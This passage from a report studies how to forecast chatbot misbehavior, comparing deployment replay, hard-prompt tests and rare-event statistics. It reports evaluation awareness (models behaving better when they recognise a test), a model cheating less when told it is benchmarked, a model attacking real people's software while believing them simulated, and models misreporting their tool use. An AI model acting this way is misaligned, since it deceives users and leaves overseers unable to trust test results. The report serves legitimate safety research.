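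| Kind of misbehavior | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in ordinary use | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,200 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in ordinary use, but the test found more violence. The test found no extremist answers, although about one reply in 22,000 in ordinary use contained extremist content. A forecaster can't correct these errors by dividing every test result by the same number, because the right divisor for violence is about 20 times the one for sexual content.

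The reason is that hard messages are a tiny part of what people write. If *h* is their share of all messages, the misbehavior rate in ordinary use is

*r* = *h* × *q*_hard + (1 − *h*) × *q*_ordinary

where each *q* is the chance of a bad reply to that type of message. A hard-prompt test measures only *q*_hard. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is hard, and that the old model fails on 10 percent of those and on 0.02 percent of the rest. That makes 21 bad replies per 100,000, and 20 of them answer ordinary messages. If a new model fails on 5 percent of the hard messages and 0.04 percent of the rest, its test result is twice as good, but its real rate nearly doubles.

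Similarly, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Hard prompts also come from old failures, so they may miss a fault that only the new model has. They are still better for finding dangers too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, and for fixing models. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in deployment.

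### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's alternative, Deployment Simulation, replays past conversations with the unreleased model. It has five steps.

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model reads the prefix and writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live product.
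3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze and predict.** Every kind of misbehavior, old or new, gets a grader, which is a set of instructions for another model to label the last reply. The researchers then stop changing the graders. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the prediction.
5. **Check.** After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

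Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a rash, got an answer and wrote back that the rash was spreading. The simulation keeps those three messages and has GPT-5.4 reply to the last one. It usually has to stop there, because the user's next message responded to GPT-5.2's reply, not GPT-5.4's. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

If *K* of *N* simulated replies are bad, the predicted rate is (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). This is a version of Laplace's rule that adds half as much to the numerator and denominator.

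Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

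The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded any conversation with an attached file, so it would miss a scandal that began with an uploaded photograph.

A subtler weakness is that the same graders produce both the prediction and the result. If the harassment grader misses half of all insults both before and after release, the prediction will still look accurate. The check in the fifth step therefore tests whether the simulation resembles real use, not whether the graders are right. OpenAI says it validated the graders but that they may be imperfect.

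### How good the predictions were

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. In the categories that also had a hard-prompt test, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of changes that large.

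The gap of 92% to 54% overstates Deployment Simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero, so the hard prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven. The comparison also includes only rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which nobody could have identified in advance. With the smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the hard prompts 16 times. The two methods disagreed in only eight of those 27 cases, and Deployment Simulation was right in six of the eight.

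Predicting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a prediction of 15 or about 6.7. That would be good enough for most release decisions, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

A forecaster could also skip the simulation and assume that each rate will match the previous model's. This takes no extra work and did about as well. Deployment Simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows bad replies per 100,000 for the cases that mattered most and for two others relevant to chatbot scandals.

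| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |

The researchers scored each prediction *p* by how surprising it made the real count of *K* bad replies among *N*:

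score = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. If each category's difference in score were equally likely to go either way, the results would favor the simulation at least this much 66 percent of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the data don't support the claim that the simulation is better overall.

That result depends heavily on a few common faults. The simulation would have the better average if fabricated facts were left out, but dropping a category because it went badly would make the test unfair. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Assuming no change is hard to beat when rates change little, but it can't warn that a rate is about to change.

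The simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall between models even when its estimates of the rate are wrong. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, so comparing them still showed the increase.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. The researchers ran their audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 and found the behavior, so the audit would have caught it before release.

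This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test was retrospective, run by people who already knew about calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 did more often than any other tracked misalignment. They might have missed a rarer or less recognizable fault. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new fault would appear in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit detects any new fault that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

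The rate predictions were also least accurate for calculator hacking. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Based on the prediction, the problem would have seemed nearly solved when it had tripled.

### When the researchers made the predictions

The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were hindcasts. Those for GPT-5.4 come closer to being forecasts, but their history has three stages.

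Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. Afterward they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. The period they were predicting, March 12 to 26, was already over, but nobody on the team looked at its results until April 21. After looking, they found that they had calculated the hard-prompt estimates wrongly and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

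| Predictions | Chance result vs. assuming no change (*p*) | Chance result vs. hard prompts (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made Deployment Simulation look worse, and the researchers published them anyway, which is a good reason to trust the rest of their results. They also say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

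Only the March predictions meet the strict definition of a forecast, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The April predictions provide nearly as good evidence, because the team had not seen the results and so could not tune the predictions to them. But GPT-5.4 had been in public use for six weeks by then, so OpenAI employees could have formed a general impression of how it behaved.

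### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the replay differs from the live product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If A is the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's, and C the real rate, then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

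A/B is the effect of using old conversations, and B/C is the effect of an unrealistic replay. The two can offset each other. If old conversations multiply the rate by 1.5 and the unrealistic replay halves it, the prediction is 75 percent of the real rate and looks quite accurate.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since addressed it. If they are right, their predictions for later models should be much better.

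Tools are harder to replay, because the same web search returns different results in April than in January. OpenAI worked on this problem using about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used a coding assistant. A second model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated session picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

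Old conversations were a smaller problem than one might expect, but in the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week while one model was deployed than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this weekly variation. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long period, and they now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

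All four releases belonged to one family of models in one product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities, since users would start asking for things nobody had asked for before.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations with users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let others publish what they wrote.

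The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of several newer models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. A few very large errors make these averages higher than the medians. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, though no model in the original conversations had shown that behavior.

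This is better than one would expect from data that is two to three years old, but it would still be only a rough guide to how often a single fault occurs. In the researchers' wider comparison of five models, 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the prediction were 10 in 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 100 in 100,000.

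WildChat did worst on faults involving tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave a chatbot in 2023. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. The biggest obstacle may be access. Sheahan and Carroll ran OpenAI's models with the company's own safety systems, but an outsider who connects to a model directly may get a different system prompt and different filters from the chatbot's users, and normally has to wait until the model is on sale.

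Researchers can at least use the same data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. GPT-5.4 may have favored other OpenAI models. Nobody has checked these results against the other companies' private conversations, so they can be used to rank the models but not to estimate how often each one misbehaves.

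### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could invalidate pre-deployment evaluations. The model might behave better during the test than it would after release, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model predict whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend), and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how it might be overseen or graded.

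| Sign of awareness | Ordinary use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times ordinary use | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times ordinary use | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognize because they looked like exams or required a file named "solution.py". The simulated conversations lacked these signs because real people had written them. This may be the strongest argument for Deployment Simulation, but the evidence comes from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A later model might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

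Newer models seem more alert to being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they linked its sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32 to 36 percent.

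The share of audits affected, 43 percent, does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of this. A forecaster can't tell from that figure alone whether to raise or lower an estimate of misbehavior.

Evidence from elsewhere points both ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and tentative experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task 34 percent of the time. When the instructions began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated 7 percent of the time. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If a model behaved like Fable 5.2 and recognized nine tests out of ten, testers would measure

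0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% ≈ 10%

and the real rate would be more than three times that. An earlier experiment by Anthropic, which the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes, fits this picture. When researchers suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

OpenAI found the opposite in autonomous agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. True and false explanations moved the results in opposite directions, so a model can fail a safety test because it misunderstands the test's purpose, without being dangerous.

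Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In some versions, it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as evidence of a fault even if the model seems to have thought it was in a simulation.

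So no fixed correction can turn the result of a test that models can recognize into a misbehavior rate for ordinary use. Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem, but its graders for dishonesty depend on reading the model's reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If models reason less openly, Deployment Simulation will still catch a slur in a reply, but it may stop detecting lies.

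### Could it have caught the past episodes?

Deployment Simulation requires earlier conversations that resemble those the product will have, the ability to run the changed product before release, and either a grader that detects the fault or an audit good enough to suggest one. The table applies these three requirements to the main episodes, without accounting for the fact that nobody had automatic graders this good in 2016.

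| Episode | Conversations to replay | What had changed | Grader among OpenAI's 20 | Could it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Private chats with XiaoIce in China | New product | Hate | Unlikely |
| Sydney, 2023 | Microsoft's tests in India | New product | Harassment | Yes |
| ChatGPT's gibberish, 2024 | Plenty | Software on some graphics chips | None | Only on the same chips |
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | None for the new feature | New feature | None | Unlikely |
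| Grok's unapproved instructions, February and May 2025 | Plenty | System prompt | None | Only if employees could not skip the test |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Plenty | The model | None | Yes, with a new grader |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Plenty | Code that restored old instructions | Hate, extremism | Yes, with the whole product |
| Grok's sexualized images, around January 2026 | Few of the right kind | Mainly what users asked for | None for images | The fault, but not the scale |
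| Talkie, 2026 | Plenty | Nothing in particular | Sexual content involving minors | Yes |

Of the launches, Sydney's is the one where replaying old conversations would most likely have revealed the problem. Microsoft had real conversations from India, some of them apparently with the same model, and the harassment grader covers hostile and threatening replies to a user. Even if only one reply in 100,000 was hostile, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have turned up about two, and even one insult like "irrelevant and doomed" would have been alarming. For Tay, replaying XiaoIce's old conversations would have been misleading, because hardly anyone in them would have told the chatbot to repeat a slur.

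OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT had already produced genuine conversations, so OpenAI lacked only a grader for flattery, and more realistic conversations would not have solved the problem. The closest of the 20 categories cover replies that reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. They would have caught the most dangerous flattery but missed the praise for bad business plans. A replay would have helped only if somebody had thought to count flattery, or if the audit had turned it up without being directed to look for it. The audit might well have done so, since the fault was obvious to the public within a weekend.

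Grok's praise of Hitler had the reverse problem, because it was easy to grade but hard to reproduce before release. Graders for hate and extremism are among the first that any developer would write, and X had plenty of threads to replay. But xAI blamed instructions that a code update had brought back for the Grok account, and a replay that used the model with the published system prompt would have missed them. To catch the fault, xAI would have had to run the replay through the updated product on the night of July 7, for a change it evidently did not consider risky. A simulation on unaffected hardware would likewise have missed the gibberish bug, because the model would have produced normal sentences.

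Talkie's characters had been abusing children for years, so MiniMax could have graded the conversations it already had instead of simulating new ones. The grader might have needed help recognizing children, because users reported their own age.

The flood of sexualized images around New Year is the one episode in which a hard-prompt test would have worked better than Deployment Simulation. Requests to undress strangers became common only in December, so a replay of November's requests would have contained few of them and predicted a low rate. That rate would have been accurate for November but far too low for January, after a joke by Musk had changed what people asked for. xAI needed to know how often Grok complied with such requests, and a tester could have measured that by giving it photographs of 100 consenting adults and asking it to put them in bikinis.

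## Rare failures: from thousands of tests to billions of conversations

Grok undressed people in photographs so often that testing it on a hundred photographs would have been enough to catch the problem. Other faults are so rare that a developer can run a million tests without seeing them, even though some user of a popular chatbot encounters them every day.

Suppose each of a chatbot's replies independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of being appalling. The chance of at least one appalling reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^*n*.

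| Replies | Chance of at least one appalling answer | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million tests | About 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million tests | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion, in one day of public use | Practically 100% | 100 |

The failure rate can be above zero even if every test is clean. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a million clean tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per million at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a billion replies a day would include about 3,000 bad ones.

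Measuring how often a rare fault occurs takes even more tests than finding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a tester needs about 10 million samples to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within roughly 10 percent. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 million that precisely would take a billion samples, as many as the chatbot's replies in a whole day. Deployment Simulation, the replay method of Williams and colleagues, cannot detect faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

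Google ran into this problem of scale in May 2024, when it began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States. Within days, one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza went viral, according to PPC Land. Google's response, *AI Overviews*, reported policy violations on less than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. But Google handles billions of queries a day. If a billion different queries a day produced summaries, there could still be up to 143 violations daily. The figure also covers only answers that broke Google's content policies, for example by being obscene or potentially harmful, so it may leave out many that were merely ridiculous.

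### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model picks its words partly at random, so every prompt has some chance of producing a bad reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A single reply shows only whether the misbehavior occurred that time. Two prompts may both get a safe reply in a test even though one would produce a bad reply once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

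The method, which Jones and most of the team developed at Anthropic, uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Riskier prompts have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: log(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because high scores are rare.
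4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches: ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert that score back to a probability: *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Between those two points, −log *p* falls by a quarter. If the scores lie on a straight line, it falls by a quarter again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

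| Number of prompts | −log *p* of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of scores above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. They give theoretical reasons for this choice, but suggest that later work should check which pattern fits each case. Even if the choice is right, ten prompts are few enough that a different test set could change the line's slope.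 A small test may also contain no prompts of the kind that cause the worst failures.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all designed to draw out instructions for making it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the test scores, typical as well as extreme.

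They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one bad reply if each prompt were tried once. They reported their average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

| What they forecast | Typical error, extrapolating from the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
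| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Many forecasts were closer than the average error of 50-fold. For the worst prompt, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86 percent of those that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. A maker would rather have a forecast that is too high than too low, since a low one could lead it to release a dangerous model.

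These errors are in forecasts of the probability that a model produces one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. The researchers mostly measured this narrower probability to save computing time. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telling keyword. The typical error for the worst prompt was then only about 1.5-fold, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether that prompt would elicit such a reply with a probability above one half.

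In another experiment, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power, and tried them with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had yet made the model favor the bad answer, which is when a maker most needs a forecast.

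The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they considered it too expensive to generate the millions or billions of prompts needed to check.

### Getting by with fewer samples

The extrapolation needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. Several groups have turned to importance sampling, a statistical method for rare events. Instead of waiting for a safe model to fail, researchers sample from a less safe version that fails often, then correct for having done so:

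*p* ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × P(*x*ᵢ)/Q(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of sampled replies, and *h* is 1 if reply *x*ᵢ is bad and 0 if it isn't. P is the chance that the real model would write that reply, and Q is the chance that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular bad reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

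In 2024, the Alignment Research Center compared importance sampling with other methods, using very small models and single-token outputs. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from a model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to whole replies from five small open models. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 replies would have had only a 5 percent chance of including a failure.

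The brute-force check also shows that trying each request once can miss most of the requests that eventually draw a harmful reply. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 dangerous requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, the model had given at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B started with the same 1.6 percent but reached only 64 percent.

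In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend safe and unsafe versions of a model in varying proportions. They measure the failure rate in blends where failures are common, then extend the trend to the safe version. On one small model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to tell which requests the model would sometimes obey. They observed the trend but have no theory to explain it, so it may not hold for other models.

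Most of these methods need more access to a commercial chatbot than outsiders have. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Pernice and Aranguri's needs a second, less safe model. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the replies. They tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. But they looked only for replies that were far too long, and they assembled their prompts from tokens by a mathematical rule. Different rules gave very different probabilities of such replies, and the researchers warn against reading any of them as the rate in public use.

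In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities far below what plain sampling could detect, though for a tiny model that writes children's stories. They mostly used one opening line and measured how often the story became very hard to read. They left accounting for the variety of real users' prompts to later work.

Angell and colleagues predicted the risk from unseen prompts, but the task was fairly easy. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each and randomly put 30 percent of the resulting prompts in the test set and 70 percent in the deployment set. For most prompts in the deployment set, the test set therefore contained other wordings of the same request. The deployment set was also only about twice as large as the test set, whereas real use is millions of times larger than a typical test.

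Even a 30-fold reduction would leave about 33 million of the billion samples in the earlier example. With importance sampling, a maker can measure rare faults using fewer samples, but still has to decide which prompts to measure them on.

### Failures come in clusters

The arithmetic at the start assumed that every reply has the same small chance of going wrong. Kim and colleagues gave three models school math problems with changing names and numbers, and found that errors could cluster around particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of a model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In two other cases, single values accounted for 81 and 86 percent of the errors. By learning which values produced the most errors and testing those more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer samples.

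A Google benchmark from November 2026 shows a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, and a model passes a family only by getting all four variants right in repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when the researchers required consistency.

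The 86 percent is lower than the single-try score, but higher than it would be if errors were independent. Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers. If each had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated in certain families.

Clustered faults matter for publicity because a user who finds one can show it to others, who will probably get the same result. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions that were simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. Their benchmark is a good place to look for embarrassing mistakes, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed.

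### Users who search for faults

The methods above treat prompts as random draws from a fixed pool, but real users look for faults, improve on one another's attempts and copy whatever works.

Suppose a chatbot fails half the time on a certain prompt that users send about once in every billion prompts. At a billion prompts a day, users send this one about once a day, and the chatbot fails about every other day. If a user then posts the prompt online and 10,000 people try it the next day, the chatbot gives about 5,000 bad replies that day. Its misbehavior rate has risen 10,000-fold without any change to the model. Tay's users spread its repeat function this way in 2016, and Grok's users did the same with bikini requests ten years later.

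Small changes to a prompt can make a harmful reply much more likely. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests, without deliberate tricks, the chance of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A user who gets a refusal can reword the request or repeat it. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 1 percent of the time, repeating it 100 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one.

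Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study users who adapt to the model, or any other difference between test prompts and real ones. Still, when users are searching for the worst prompt, forecasting how bad it will be is more useful than forecasting the average rate. The prompts in the main experiment were also deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, but a model wrote them independently of one another, while people online can build on the best attempt so far. A few hundred attempts that build on earlier ones might find a prompt that a million random ones would miss. None of these studies measured how many random prompts it takes to match one determined user, so a forecaster doesn't know how far to extrapolate.

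Jones and colleagues also suggest recalculating the forecast as new prompts arrive while a chatbot is in service. This would detect a new trick only once people began using it, so it might give the maker a few hours' warning, but none before release.

### From a rare reply to a headline

These methods estimate whether a fault exists and, if users behave like the test prompts, how often they will trigger it. The chance that somebody notices and reports the fault is much less certain. The invented reporting chances used earlier were one in a million for a private reply and 1 percent for a public one. At those rates, a chatbot that gives 100 appalling answers a day has about a 4 percent chance of causing a news story within a year if it chats in private, and a 63 percent chance on the first day if it posts in public. A tenfold error in the misbehavior rate would matter far less than the 10,000-fold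 difference between those reporting chances.

A single striking reply can make the news, as happened in November 2024 when Gemini told a student to die. A forecaster who knew exactly how often Gemini wrote such replies could have predicted that one would probably appear eventually, but not that this student would get it or that reporters would hear of it.

Rare-event methods would have added little to forecasts of most of the main episodes, because those faults were not rare. Users found ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend and Grok's praise of Hitler within hours. Both faults followed changes to the product, so an estimate for the previous version would have been out of date. The methods suit a heavily used chatbot that stays the same for months, or a maker choosing between two versions that both show no faults in ordinary tests.

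Some embarrassing screenshots are fake. According to The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*, Google said that most of the screenshots of its search summaries circulating in May 2024 were fake, but admitted that some strange and wrong answers were real. A fake screenshot can damage a product's reputation as quickly as real misbehavior, and testing the model can't predict how many people will make one.

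## What a credible forecasting method would need

Incident counts, safety ratings, replayed conversations and rare-event statistics all measure something relevant to the next chatbot scandal. Nobody appears to have combined them into dated forecasts about named products and then checked those forecasts against what happened. One of the easiest mistakes for anyone who tries is to look back at a scandal and wrongly remember having predicted it.

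### Evidence frozen at a date

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this mistake. In the first, students in Israel read a roughly 150-word description of an event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four outcomes. Some read only the description, while others also read a sentence, often false, about how the event ended.

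| What the students read about the ending | Chance of a British victory | Chance of a Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% |

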